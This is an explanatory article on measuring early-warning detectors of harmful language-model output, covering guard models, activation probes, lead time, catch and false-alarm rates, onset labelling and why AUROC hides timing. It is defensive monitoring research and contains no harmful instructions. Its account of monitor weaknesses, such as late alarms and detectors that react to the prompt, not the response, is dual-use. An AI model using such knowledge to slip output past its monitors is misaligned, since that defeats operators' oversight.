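# Lead time, catch rate and false-positive rate in early-warning detectors of harmful model output

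## What an early-warning detector does and how its results are counted

An early-warning detector is a program that monitors a language model's output as the model produces it and raises an alarm when harmful text seems to be coming. The operator decides what counts as harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon or a destructive command from a model that controls a computer. Designs vary considerably, but testers want to know how many harmful cases a detector catches, how far ahead it warns, and how often it raises a false alarm.

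### Why a check on the finished answer comes too late

A language model writes in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model uses the prompt and all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, appends it, and repeats the process until the response ends. A run is one complete response, or one complete trajectory of an agent, which is a model that takes a series of actions. A run's prefix is the part that exists at a given moment, and a detector can use only that part.

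Many applications show users text as the model generates it. OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming API responses* explains that the company's servers generate the whole output before sending any of it by default, but with streaming, an application can start printing the beginning while the model continues with the rest. The guide warns that partial text may be harder to evaluate. OpenAI's own moderation scores arrive only once the full output is available, and by then the user of a streaming application may have read it.

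*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes two bad options for an operator who checks only complete outputs. Sending the text immediately lets harmful passages reach the user before anyone can withdraw them, while holding it until the check is done makes every user wait, including the great majority who asked for nothing harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) also notes that holding text back loses the speed that streaming is meant to provide. It still recommends a short buffer for the most severe kinds of content, because a detector that fires after the harm has begun has already let some of it through.

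How far ahead a detector can warn of harm depends on where in the run the harm begins, called the onset. *Kelp* (2025), a paper on a streaming safeguard, used a language model to locate the first harmful word in each of its samples and found it among the first ten tokens in only 1.25% of them. In the first training set that Lenin and colleagues built, by contrast, 141,599 of the 144,721 unsafe responses (about 98%) were harmful from the first token, since the models that wrote them tended to start answering immediately. A detector that reads only the output cannot warn ahead of harm that starts at token one, so the source of the harmful runs limits how much early warning any test can find.

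### What the detector reads and how it raises an alarm

Some detectors read text, including guard models, which are separate language models trained to judge whether text is harmful. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model with two versions. The first reads a finished response and generates a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe. The second, the streaming version, labels each token as it arrives. An operator could use the first version on a live response by repeatedly resubmitting the text as it grows. Qwen Team simulated this at intervals of 32 tokens, but the computation required grew far faster with length than it did for the streaming version. The streaming version scored about two points lower on average on the same benchmarks, a small drop given that it judges each token without seeing the rest of the response.

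A probe reads the monitored model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally on the way to each token. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, train linear probes, which are about as simple as a classifier can be. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the score at position $t$ is

$$s_t = \sigma(w^\top h_t + b),$$

where $h_t$ is the vector of activations at one layer of the model, $w$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model computes $h_t$ anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing to run. A guard model has to process every token itself, though a small one can be quick: Lenin and colleagues measured 0.37 milliseconds per token for each response when one graphics processor monitored 64 responses at once.

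Guards and probes are more similar than they look. Like a probe, the streaming guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* ends in a linear layer over activations, but the activations are the guard's own. The practical difference is that a guard works on any model whose text the operator can see, while a probe needs access to the model's internals.

Signals that take less computation can be much worse. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, monitored a model's solutions to mathematical problems, first with an external verifier and then with only the probabilities the model had assigned to its own tokens. At a false-alarm rate of about 30% on correct solutions, the verifier caught more than 90% of the wrong ones, while the token probabilities, which required no extra computation, caught around half.

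Whatever the detector reads, it produces a score at each position, and a higher score means more suspicion. The operator sets a threshold $\tau$. The detector flags every position where $s_t \ge \tau$, and in the simplest design the first flag is the first alarm:

$$\alpha = \min\{t : s_t \ge \tau\}.$$

(Schirmer and colleagues score safety instead of danger, so their alarm goes off when the score falls below the threshold. The logic is the same.)

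Many detectors wait for more than one flag, because a single high score may be noise. Qwen Team require two flagged tokens in a row. Li and colleagues count flagged tokens and stop the response at the $k$-th, where the operator chooses $k$. Lenin and colleagues raise the alarm at one token scoring at least 0.975 or at two consecutive tokens each scoring at least 0.70. The single-token threshold is there to catch very short harmful answers. Their multilingual guard lacks this threshold and needs three consecutive flags, so it cannot catch a harmful answer of one or two tokens. Under any of these rules, the first alarm is the first position at which the rule is met.

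The detector only produces a signal. The surrounding application can then stop the response, replace the rest with safe text, have the model generate the answer again, or hand the conversation to a different model. It can also call a human reviewer or a stronger checker that uses more computing time. The choice of action affects how much harm a false alarm does. Cutting off a nurse's question about overdose thresholds does real damage, while running a second automatic check only takes a little computing time. Operators also need more warning when they rely on a human reviewer, who cannot halt a response within a token or so as software can.

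### Classifying, detecting and warning

De Negri and colleagues separate three tasks that papers on this subject often call "detection". Suppose a response turns harmful at token 300.

- Response classification gives one verdict on the finished response: did it contain the harm or not?
- Detection of harm under way asks, at each position, whether the harm has already begun. The right answer is no up to token 299 and yes from token 300.
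- Early warning asks whether the harm is about to begin. De Negri and colleagues count the 256 positions just before the onset as the window for a warning.

Only early warning gives the operator a chance to act before any harmful text exists. A detector can be excellent at one of the other jobs and useless for this one. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* shows this for repetition, a failure in which a model falls into a loop and repeats itself until it runs out of space. De Negri and colleagues trained probes on several models and set each threshold so that at most 5% of healthy responses in a validation set raised an alarm. On a model named Apertus, the basic probe caught practically every looping response, with a median first alarm 172 tokens before the loop. On Mistral, another open model, the same kind of probe caught 99%, but the median first alarm came 108 tokens after the loop had started.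 The two probes look equal if judged only by the share of loops they caught. Repetition is a narrow failure, and the numbers may well be different for harmful content, but the distinction between detection and early warning applies to any kind of failure.

### The four outcomes

A run is harmful if the harmful behaviour occurs when the operator lets the run finish, and benign if it does not. If the detector cut a response short, testers could not tell whether the alarm was right, so they let the runs finish and record where the alarm would have come.

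Each run then ends in one of four ways. The numbers below are from an invented test on 1,000 runs, 200 of which are harmful.

| | At least one alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful run | caught: 180 | missed: 20 |
| Benign run | false alarm: 40 | correctly silent: 760 |

The catch rate is the share of harmful runs with at least one alarm, here 180 out of 200, or 90%. An alarm counts however late it comes. The false-positive rate is the share of benign runs with at least one alarm, here 40 out of 800, or 5%. The false-positive rate is easily confused with the share of alarms that are false, which in the example is 40 out of 220, or 18%. That share depends on how common harmful runs are, and they are usually far rarer in real use than in a test set.

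Lead time is the position of the onset minus the position of the first alarm. With the onset at token 300, an alarm at token 260 has a lead of 40 tokens and an alarm at token 310 has a lead of −10. A missed run has no lead time, so averages leave it out. A detector that caught only 5 of the 200 harmful runs, each 100 tokens before the onset, would have an average lead of 100 tokens despite being nearly worthless. The catch rate at lead $L$ avoids this problem because it is the share of all harmful runs, including missed ones, whose first alarm comes at least $L$ tokens before the onset. If 120 of the 180 caught runs had their first alarm at least 20 tokens before the onset, the catch rate at lead 20 is 120 out of 200, or 60%.

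Few papers use exactly these names. Schirmer and colleagues take their terms from statistical testing, De Negri and colleagues use terms closer to those of alarm systems, and Li and colleagues use the term "missing alarm rate".

| Term | Other names | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | recall, true-positive rate, power, detection rate | Some papers give the share missed instead: false-negative rate, missing alarm rate, type II error |
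| False-positive rate | false-alarm rate, type I error | Some papers count tokens or sentences instead of runs |
| Lead time | lead | Some papers subtract the other way round, so that a negative number is a warning |
| No equivalent | detection delay | Often the time from the start of the run to the alarm |

Detection delay is the measure readers are most likely to misread. Schirmer and colleagues define it as the fraction of the run that has passed by the first alarm, averaged over the runs caught. An alarm at token 260 of a 1,000-token response has a delay of 26% whether the harm began at token 300 or at token 30. Li and colleagues' headline result is a similar measure. Their monitor needs, on average, only the first 18% of a response, but the harm may have started before that point.

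### Early alarms that carry no information

An alarm long before the onset can mean that the detector has picked up a sign of what is coming, or that it goes off at almost anything. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes a test in which human annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses. Two streaming monitors, the larger Qwen3Guard and the one by Li and colleagues, tended to fire before the marked onsets. *NExT-Guard* calls these alarms premature and suggests that keywords may have triggered them. By the definition of lead time, however, the same alarms count as good warnings. Only the monitors' behavior on benign responses can show which interpretation is right.

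Lenin and colleagues ran that comparison on an early version of their own guard. They built 332 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same prompt, with one response that turns harmful partway through and one that stays safe. On the harmful responses, the median first alarm came 40 tokens before the onset of harm. The guard fired on both responses in 45.8% of the pairs, on the harmful one alone in 13.9%, and never on the safe one alone. Its catch rate was therefore 59.7% and its false-positive rate 45.8%. Lenin and colleagues conclude that the guard was responding mainly to the prompt, which the two responses share, rather than to the answer. The false-positive rate would probably be lower on everyday traffic, because the safe responses were hard cases by design, but the 40-token lead would still have little to do with the content of the response.

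A detector can catch some failures by chance. As a baseline, De Negri and colleagues calculated the results of a detector that flags tokens at random, just often enough to raise an alarm on 5% of healthy responses. On Apertus, it would catch 32% of the looping responses, because a loop runs on to the length limit and a longer response has more chances of being flagged. About a quarter of those alarms would come before the loop began.

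In the limiting case, a detector ignores the output and raises an alarm at the first token of every run. In the invented test above, it catches all 200 harmful runs. Its lead time is the longest that each run allows, 299 tokens where the onset is at token 300, and no detector that reads the output can beat its catch rate at any lead. It also fires on all 800 benign runs, a false-positive rate of 100%. Anyone who accepts that many false alarms can get a perfect catch rate and the longest possible lead time, so those two figures alone cannot establish that a detector works.

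## Marking the onset and measuring lead time

Lead time is measured from the detector's first alarm to the onset of harm. The detector's log records the alarm, but someone has to read the run and decide where the harm begins. Marking the onset 50 tokens too late makes the run's lead time 50 tokens too long. Testers therefore have to settle how they mark the onset before they compare detectors.

### How finely annotators mark the harm

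The coarsest labels record only whether a run turned out harmful. They are enough to calculate a catch rate and a false-positive rate, but they contain no timing information. *NExT-Guard* compares streaming monitors with such labels and counts a response as flagged if the monitor triggers anywhere in it, so a monitor that fires at token 5 gets the same score as one that fires at the last token.

Some evaluators estimate lead time from outcome labels by counting back from the end of the run. According to De Negri and colleagues, Huang and colleagues do this for PrefixGuard (2026), a system that warns of failures in agent runs. Suppose an agent makes its fatal mistake at step 20 of 50 and the alarm comes at step 40. Measured from the end of the run, the alarm is ten steps early, but it comes twenty steps after the mistake.

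Sentence-level labels locate the harm within a response. Qwen Team used them to test the timing of their streaming guard, because annotators seldom agree on the exact token. They split each response into sentences and asked annotators to mark the first one that was unsafe or controversial. In their published example, a response to a question about self-harm, the first sentence gives general information about the danger, and annotators marked the second, where the methods begin. Qwen Team dropped responses with inconsistent annotations, which left 813 ordinary responses and 569 that also include the model's reasoning before its answer. This makes the labels more reliable but probably also makes the test easier, because the remaining cases have the clearest onsets. Sentence labels are also too coarse to measure short lead times. If the marked sentence is 25 tokens long, an alarm at its fifth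 token could be up to 20 tokens ahead of the first harmful word or a few tokens behind it.

Measuring an exact lead time requires marking the onset at a single token. De Negri and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every response that ran to the length limit and quote the words where the loop began. They located the quotation in the text and asked human reviewers to check it. When the reviewer and the model agreed that a response was looping, the reviewer kept the model's onset in 92% of cases for Llama (the third open model in the study), 87% for Mistral and 74% for Apertus. Most of the corrections on Llama and Mistral were small. On Apertus, 13 of the 139 onsets were wrong by at least 256 tokens, usually because the model had marked the loop too late, which makes alarms raised after the loop began look like early warnings. Only one person reviewed each response, so there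 is no estimate of how much two careful readers would differ. The onset of harmful content is probably harder to locate than the onset of a loop.

### FineHarm and the first 18% of a response

Training a detector takes thousands of token labels, so developers automate the labelling. Qwen Team cuts each harmful response off at every token in turn and has several language models continue it from there. If at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe or controversial, the token becomes a candidate for the onset. Because language models sometimes write harmful text whatever comes before, another model also judges the prefix without considering how it might continue. The onset is the earliest token that passes both tests. The continuations show where harm becomes likely, while the judge identifies where it is already present in the text. These points can be some distance apart, and an alarm between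 them is late relative to the earlier point but early relative to the later one.

Li and colleagues used a simpler method to label FineHarm, the dataset of 29,000 prompts and responses on which they trained their Streaming Content Monitor. They asked a language model to label each sentence as harmful or benign, and discarded responses whose sentence labels contradicted the response's overall label. In every harmful sentence, they labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful, but not function words such as prepositions. They had first tried two more direct methods: finding words to which an uncensored model and its safety-trained version gave very different probabilities, and asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words. Neither method produced labels they considered reasonable.

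FineHarm therefore labels a token harmful if it is a noun, verb or adjective in a sentence judged harmful. If the language model judged the sentence "open the window and climb inside" harmful because it came from a burglar's guide, the rule would label "window" harmful too. The labels place the onset at the first noun, verb or adjective of the first harmful sentence, which is accurate only to within a sentence or so. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may miss subtler kinds of harm.

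Even so, the labels would support a rough measure of lead time, but the monitor's best-known timing result does not use them. Li and colleagues report that the monitor stops about half of harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%, and that it reads 18% of a response on average. These are detection delays counted from the start of the response, so they depend on the response's length but not on where the harm begins. An alarm at token 90 comes after 18% of a 500-token response but after only 9% of a 1,000-token one, so the monitor appears faster on the longer response even though it read the same number of tokens.

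Li and colleagues found that harmful words are spread roughly evenly over the responses in FineHarm and make up about a third of the words in the harmful ones. The first tenth of these responses should then have its share of harmful words, so an alarm at 18% must often come after the harm has begun. The 18% figure measures how much text the monitor read, and it cannot establish that the monitor gave any warning. The monitor may still be very useful, since stopping a 500-token response after 90 tokens spares the user the other 410.

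### Alarms that come before the onset

Marking the onset at a sentence or token lets testers sort alarms into early, on time and late. Qwen Team count an exact hit when the first flagged token falls inside the sentence that annotators marked, and their guard achieved this in nearly 86% of ordinary responses. When the responses included the model's reasoning, the guard detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. De Negri and colleagues point out that Qwen Team report alarms before the marked sentence separately and give no credit for them. Every response in the timing test is unsafe, so the test does not measure how often the guard fires on safe ones.

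Evaluators have good reasons to disagree about whether to credit an alarm that comes before any harmful text. Nothing in the text at that point can confirm that the alarm was right, and the harm may have followed by coincidence. But giving the alarm no credit penalises the detector for warning early, which is its purpose.

A single response cannot show whether an early alarm is reliable. In an example from Li and colleagues, a response first explains that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then continues with "However" and gives a step-by-step guide for people determined to do it anyway. Li and colleagues cite "However" as a cue that their monitor picks up before the harmful content. An alarm at that word would be correct in this response, but many harmless responses also contain it.

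The same alarm can count as on time under one convention and late under another. Suppose the first unsafe sentence covers tokens 290 to 320 and the first harmful word is token 300. The table shows how four possible first alarms score under four conventions. StreamGuard, which forecasts harm in likely continuations, accepts any alarm up to the end of the first unsafe sentence. Itkin's method, explained below, measures the delay after the onset.

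| Scoring | Alarm at 260 | Alarm at 295 | Alarm at 310 | Alarm at 340 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Negri and colleagues | warning, 40 tokens ahead | warning, 5 tokens ahead | detection, 10 tokens late | detection, 40 tokens late |
| StreamGuard | timely | timely | timely | late |
| Qwen Team | early, no credit | hit | hit | late |
| Itkin | charged like a miss | charged like a miss | delay of 10 tokens | delay of 40 tokens |

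The alarm at token 260 is the best of the four by one standard and as bad as no alarm by another.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) handles the problem sensibly in a different setting, emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow set of examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Here a run is a whole training run, and the danger point is the checkpoint at which the measured rate of misalignment first reaches 6%. Under the paper's standard scoring, a flag at any checkpoint below 6% is a false positive, even if the model reaches 6% shortly afterwards. The paper therefore also reports lead times, and it separates early alarms on runs that later became dangerous from false alarms on runs that stayed benign. Five of the flags that the standard scoring had counted as false positives were early alarms. In the 24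 runs that had both an alarm and a danger point, 4 alarms came early, 16 came at the danger point and 4 came late. Neither the false-positive count nor the average lead of 0.4 training steps would have made clear that most alarms came at the danger point.

The same separation works for text. An early alarm on a harmful run counts as lead time and never as a false positive, but this leaves open how many of these early alarms would occur by chance.

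### Delay after the onset

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measures how long a detector takes to react after a model starts to hallucinate, meaning to make claims that its source material does not support. It uses RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which human annotators marked the hallucinated passages. The test set has 2,700 responses, 943 of which contain at least one hallucination. Delay is the position of the alarm minus the position of the onset, so it is lead time with the sign reversed.

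Itkin treats the onset as a change point. A detector reads a set of features at each token, and these follow one probability distribution, $P_0$, while the text is faithful and another, $P_1$, from the onset on. The more the distributions differ, the more evidence each hallucinated token provides. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(P_1 \| P_0)$ measures the average evidence per token, in units called nats. A detector that may raise only one false alarm per $\gamma$ tokens of faithful text has to collect about $\ln \gamma$ nats before it fires. When $\gamma$ is large, the expected delay of any detector therefore satisfies, approximately,

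$$\text{delay} \ge \frac{\ln \gamma}{D(P_1 \| P_0)}.$$

Itkin estimates $D$ at about 3.5 nats. With $\gamma = 100$ (a false-alarm rate of 1%), the lower bound is $4.6 / 3.5 \approx 1.3$ tokens. Another way of estimating $D$ gives 2.8 nats and a bound of 1.6 tokens, so the bound is reasonably stable.

The 1% is a rate per token, or one false alarm in every 100 tokens of faithful text. The responses average about 120 tokens, so a detector at this setting would raise roughly one false alarm per clean response, which few operators would accept. Itkin calculates that raising an alarm on only 1% of clean responses would require a rate near 0.01% per token. Raising $\gamma$ to 12,000 to match gives a bound of about 2.7 tokens, which is still very short because the bound grows only with the logarithm of $\gamma$.

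Actual detectors were far from this bound. At the 1% rate per token, the fastest one, a recurrent network that accumulates evidence from token to token, took 11.5 tokens on average to detect the hallucinations it caught, which were only 24% of the total. A simpler classifier that scored each token separately took 17.9 tokens but caught 40%. Comparing delay alone would favor the network, even though it missed many more hallucinations. Itkin also computes a delay that counts all the tokens left in the response for each miss, and by that measure the detectors took between 56 and 66 tokens. Most of the gap between the network and the bound arises because the network's score preserved less than a quarter of the evidence in the features.

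The bound has little bearing on early warning because Itkin's model assumes that the text just before a hallucination looks like any other faithful text. Under that assumption, a detector has no evidence to warn from and an alarm before the onset can only be luck, so it makes sense to penalize early alarms like misses. If harmful responses do contain signs of the harm before it begins, the assumption fails and the bound no longer limits how early an alarm can be. Each kind of harm has to be tested for such signs.

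### Separating foresight from luck

The random detector that De Negri and colleagues use as a baseline also serves as a reference for early alarms. It flags each token with the same small probability $q$, whatever the text, so the chance that a response of $T$ tokens gets at least one flag is

$$p(T) = 1 - (1-q)^T.$$

De Negri and colleagues choose $q$ so that this chance, averaged over the healthy validation responses, equals the false-alarm budget. The budget is the largest share of healthy responses allowed to raise an alarm.

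As an invented example, suppose every benign response is 500 tokens long and the budget is 5%. Then $q$ is about 0.0001, or one flag in 10,000 tokens. If a harmful response is 1,000 tokens long and turns harmful at token 300, the chance of a random alarm somewhere in it is 9.8%, and the chance of one before the onset is 3.0%. About 31% of the random detector's successful catches would therefore be early, because the harm begins 30% of the way through. A real detector with 31% of its alarms ahead of the onset would be no better than chance at early warning by this measure, however long its leads were.

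On Apertus, 66% of the basic probe's first alarms came before the loop, compared with 25% of random alarms. The figures were 59% and 34% on Llama, and 26% and 17% on Mistral. De Negri and colleagues also tried untrained rules that measured repetition in the text or the model's confidence, but none did much better than random alarms.

These percentages cover only caught runs, and random alarms miss about two thirds of the loops. Multiplying each percentage by its catch rate gives the share of all looping responses that got an alarm in time. The probe's share is at least four times that of random alarms on all three models: 66% against 8% on Apertus, 59% against 10% on Llama, and 26% against 6% on Mistral.

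A detector can outperform the random detector without picking up early signs of harm. The random detector treats all tokens alike, but a real one may become more likely to flag a response simply because it is long. On Apertus and Llama, most loops begin after a healthy response would have ended, so a detector that responded only to length would appear to predict them. De Negri and colleagues found that all their probes flagged healthy responses more often as the responses got longer.

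Another useful check is whether flags become more frequent as the onset approaches. On Apertus, the basic probe flagged 19% of the last 256 tokens before the loop and 6% of the tokens before that. On Llama the shares were 9% and 3%. On Mistral they were 3% and 5%, so there was no rise. The evidence that the probe predicts the loop is fairly good on Apertus and Llama but weak on Mistral, even though the Mistral probe beat random alarms. For harmful content, the prompt is another likely source of early alarms unrelated to the response. Using paired responses to the same prompt, as Lenin and colleagues did, is a good control for this.

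Very long leads are the most suspect, since an alarm 2,000 tokens before the onset may have little connection with it. For this reason, clinical alarm systems often count an event as caught only if the alarm comes within a set window before it. De Negri and colleagues' 256-token window has a similar purpose.

### Lead time over a set of runs

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of harmful runs, $o_r$ the onset in run $r$ and $\alpha_r$ its first alarm. The lead time of the run and the catch rate at lead $L$ are

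$$\ell_r = o_r - \alpha_r, \qquad C(L) = \frac{|\{r \in \mathcal{F} : \ell_r \ge L\}|}{|\mathcal{F}|}.$$

A missed run has $\alpha_r = \infty$, so it counts only in the denominator. The following ten harmful runs, also invented, show how misleading the average lead time among caught runs can be. One detector monitors all ten, first with a loose threshold and then with a strict one.

| Run | Lead, loose threshold | Lead, strict threshold |
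|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 80 |
| 2 | 90 | 50 |
| 3 | 60 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 15 |
| 5 | 20 | missed |
| 6 | 10 | missed |
| 7 | −5 | missed |
| 8 | −30 | missed |
| 9 | missed | missed |
| 10 | missed | missed |

Raising the threshold cannot produce an earlier alarm, because any score that passes the strict threshold also passes the loose one. In runs 1 to 4 the alarm came later, and in runs 5 to 8 it no longer came at all. Yet the median lead among caught runs rose from 30 tokens to 40. The runs that dropped out had the shortest leads, and losing them raised the median by more than the later alarms lowered it. Someone who saw only the medians would wrongly conclude that the strict threshold gives earlier warning.

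The catch rate at lead 20 correctly shows that the strict threshold gives fewer early warnings. It falls from 5 out of 10 with the loose threshold to 3 out of 10 with the strict one, and the plain catch rate falls from 8 out of 10 to 4 out of 10. Ranking missed runs below every caught one also corrects the median. The loose threshold then has a median lead of 15 tokens, while the strict one has no median lead because it misses more than half of the runs. The loose threshold may still be the worse choice, since it will also fire on more benign runs.

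Researchers in other fields already report warnings this way. *BATON* (2026) is a benchmark for predicting when control of a car will pass between the driver and the automation. It fixes the number of false alarms per hour of driving and reports the share of events predicted at least one, two or three seconds ahead. In one test, a model allowed one false alarm an hour caught 28% of the events, and 24% at least two seconds ahead. The median lead time among caught events was 3.0 seconds, the longest the test allowed. Reported alone, that median would make the model look close to perfect, even though it missed 72% of the events.

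### How much lead is enough

The right value of $L$ depends on how long the operator needs to act. The model keeps generating while the detector computes its score and the application responds, so the lead has to cover the tokens that appear in the meantime. If the operator holds back some tokens before showing them, these count in the operator's favour. The lead required is

$$L_{\text{req}} = v\,(t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{react}}) - b,$$

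where $v$ is the generation speed in tokens per second, the two times are in seconds, and $b$ is the number of tokens in the buffer. At 60 tokens a second, with 0.3 seconds for detection and reaction together and no buffer, the operator needs a lead of 18 tokens.

The detector may account for very little of this delay. A call to the guard in *SentGuard* (2026) takes 36 milliseconds on average, during which a model produces about 2 tokens at 60 tokens a second and about 6 at 160. People are far slower, and a reviewer who takes 20 seconds would need a lead of 1,200 tokens at 60 tokens a second. That is longer than many complete responses, so an operator who relies on human review has to pause the model when the alarm goes off.

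A buffer of 10 tokens reduces the required lead time from 18 tokens to 8. With a buffer of 40 tokens, the size Qwen Team used when testing their guard in a system that rewinds and rewrites unsafe text, it becomes −22, so the alarm can come 22 tokens after the onset without the user seeing anything harmful. At 60 tokens a second, the 40-token buffer delays the start of the text by about two thirds of a second. For an agent that issues commands, holding back text doesn't help unless the application also holds back the commands.

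The loose threshold gives enough warning in 5 of the ten runs without a buffer, 6 with the 10-token buffer and 7 with the 40-token buffer. The strict threshold gives enough warning in 3, 4 and 4 runs, respectively. A detector that rarely warns in advance may therefore work well for an operator who can use a large buffer.

Some detectors check the text in chunks, so a score for tokens 1 to 32 does not exist until token 32 has arrived. If that score triggers the first alarm, the alarm time is token 32, even if the suspicious word was token 10. Recording the alarm at token 10 would overstate the lead time by 22 tokens.

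### Moving the onset

Reasonable annotators can also follow different rules for where harm begins. Suppose a model agrees to a dangerous request at token 200 and gives its first usable instruction at token 230. One team might mark the onset at the agreement and another at the instruction. For an alarm at token 190, the lead is 10 tokens by the first rule and 40 by the other. Whatever the position of the alarm,

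$$(o_r + 30) - \alpha_r = \ell_r + 30,$$

so moving the onset 30 tokens later adds 30 tokens to every lead.

If the onsets in all ten runs move 30 tokens later while the detector, responses and alarms stay the same, the median lead among caught runs rises from 30 to 60 tokens under the loose threshold and from 40 to 70 under the strict one. The catch rate at lead 20 rises from 5 out of 10 to 7 out of 10 for the loose threshold, and from 3 to 4 for the strict one. De Negri and colleagues note that their lead times depend on such a choice. They place the onset at the first token of the first loop, before a reader could know that the text will repeat, and any later onset would make their probes look better.

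Comparing a detector with random alarms does not remove this effect. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token response, moving the onset from token 300 to token 330 raises the chance of an early random alarm only from 3.0% to 3.3%. A detector that usually fires just after the harm begins gains far more, because a small shift turns most of its late alarms into early ones. The lead times of two detectors are therefore comparable only if the same rule fixed the onset for both. For an operator, the most useful rule is to mark the onset at the first token that the user should never see.

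## Why AUROC and accuracy do not show early warning

Many papers on probes give no lead times. They rate a detector by how well it separates harmful runs from benign ones, usually using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC does not depend on when the detector fires, so a detector that fires only at the very end of a harmful run can have an almost perfect AUROC.

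### Calculating AUROC

Testers give each run a single score and compare every harmful run with every benign run. AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the harmful run has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three harmful runs score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40, and four benign runs score 0.60, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The harmful run scores higher in 11 of the 12 pairs (all except 0.40 against 0.60), so the AUROC is 0.92. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

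AUROC is the area under the curve that plots a detector's catch rate against its false-positive rate. Both rates climb from 0 to 100% as the threshold moves from the top of its range to the bottom. The area equals the share of pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless output, in which the detector scores the harmful output higher. Because it covers the whole curve, AUROC is an average over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use because they cause too many false alarms. Gao (2026) argues that a good AUROC does not establish that a detector has a workable alarm rule.

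A detector that reads a run token by token produces hundreds of scores, and testers normally keep only the highest:

$$S_r = \max_t s_t.$$

Scoring a run by its highest score, $S_r$, is reasonable because the run raises an alarm at threshold $\tau$ exactly when $S_r \ge \tau$. This is enough to sort runs into caught, missed, false alarm and correctly silent, but it doesn't record when the alarm was raised. Suppose the harm begins at token 300. One detector's score stays low until it jumps to 0.95 at token 260, and another's stays low until it makes the same jump at token 900. Both give the run a score of 0.95. If they do this on every harmful run and their scores on benign runs match, they have the same AUROC, although the first raises its alarm 40 tokens before the harm begins and the second raises it 600 tokens after.

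Accuracy, the share of runs that the detector classifies correctly, uses the same run scores. When failures are rare, accuracy is high even for a detector that never raises an alarm. In the main test by De Negri and colleagues, loops made up 3.2% of responses from Apertus, 7.8% from Llama and 8.6% from Mistral, so such a detector would have an accuracy of 96.8%, 92.2% and 91.4%, respectively.

### Long runs get high scores

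Taking the highest score also makes AUROC sensitive to length. Suppose a detector gives every token a random number. In a pair of runs, the highest number is equally likely to fall on any token of either run, so the longer run has the higher score with probability

$$\frac{T_1}{T_1 + T_2},$$

where $T_1$ is the length of the longer run and $T_2$ that of the shorter. With 4,096 and 500 tokens, this is 0.89. In the looping study, every looping response ran to the limit of 4,096 tokens, while most healthy responses were far shorter. The random alarms that De Negri and colleagues used as a baseline had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90 without reading a word of the text.

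Medical researchers have met the same problem in reverse. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. Patients without sepsis had longer records because testers follow them to the end of their stay, but follow the others only until sepsis begins. The longer records produced higher peak scores by chance, which lowered the AUROC. When the researchers shortened the records of patients without sepsis to match the others, the same model's AUROC rose by 0.08 on data from Berlin hospitals and by 0.04 on American data.

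Response length can raise or lower a harmful-text detector's AUROC, depending on the test set. If the harmful responses are long sets of instructions and the benign ones are short refusals, length will raise the AUROC.

### The PREWARN protocol

De Negri and colleagues propose PREWARN, an evaluation that retains timing information. Its three-step protocol requires a score for every token, an annotated onset for every failing run, and an error budget.

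1. Set the threshold on validation data, at the lowest value that keeps the error rate within the budget, and then leave it alone.
2. Run the detector with that threshold on separate test data and record every flag and every first alarm.
3. Compare the alarms with the onsets.

The error budget for loops is a limit on false alarms, set at 5% in the main results. De Negri and colleagues suggest that someone monitoring harmful content might instead limit the share of missed failures, since a miss can be worse than a false alarm.

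The third step produces several measures, including the catch rate, the median lead among caught runs, and the share of caught runs whose first alarm comes before the onset. Another is warning coverage, the share of tokens flagged by the detector in the 256 positions before the onset, pooled over all failing runs.

De Negri and colleagues study only repetitive looping and leave harmful content to future work. How often a probe can predict a loop is little evidence of how often one could predict instructions for a weapon. The problem with AUROC still applies to harmful content, because it comes from taking the highest score, which is not specific to loops.

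The three models were Apertus-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, all small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Each gave 10 responses to each of 3,630 prompts in mathematics, programming, medicine and general instruction following. De Negri and colleagues used five of the seven prompt sources for training, validation and the main test, and kept the other two for a separate test on unfamiliar material. Four reviewers checked all 1,024 verdicts that the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, gave on test responses that reached the token limit. They confirmed 97% to 99% of the looping verdicts, but they could see the judge's verdict and reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree.

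### Equal AUROC, different timing

One baseline is a length rule that fires only when a response reaches the 4,096-token limit, on the last token. Every looping response reaches the limit and almost no healthy one does, so the rule separates the two groups almost perfectly. But it gives no early warning, because by the time it fires the loop has used all the available tokens.

The next table compares this rule with random alarms and with the basic probe, which De Negri and colleagues call "frozen" because it leaves the model's activations unchanged. They subtract the onset from the alarm. I reverse their signs here, so a positive lead means the alarm came before the onset.

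| Model | Detector | AUROC | Catch rate | First alarms before the onset | Median lead (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | random alarms | 0.8901 | 32% | 25% | −985 |
| | length rule | 0.9990 | 100% | 0% | −3,276 |
| | frozen probe | 0.9994 | 100% | 66% | +172 |
| Llama | random alarms | 0.8810 | 29% | 34% | −632 |
| | length rule | 0.9988 | 100% | 0% | −2,958 |
| | frozen probe | 0.9986 | 100% | 59% | +137 |
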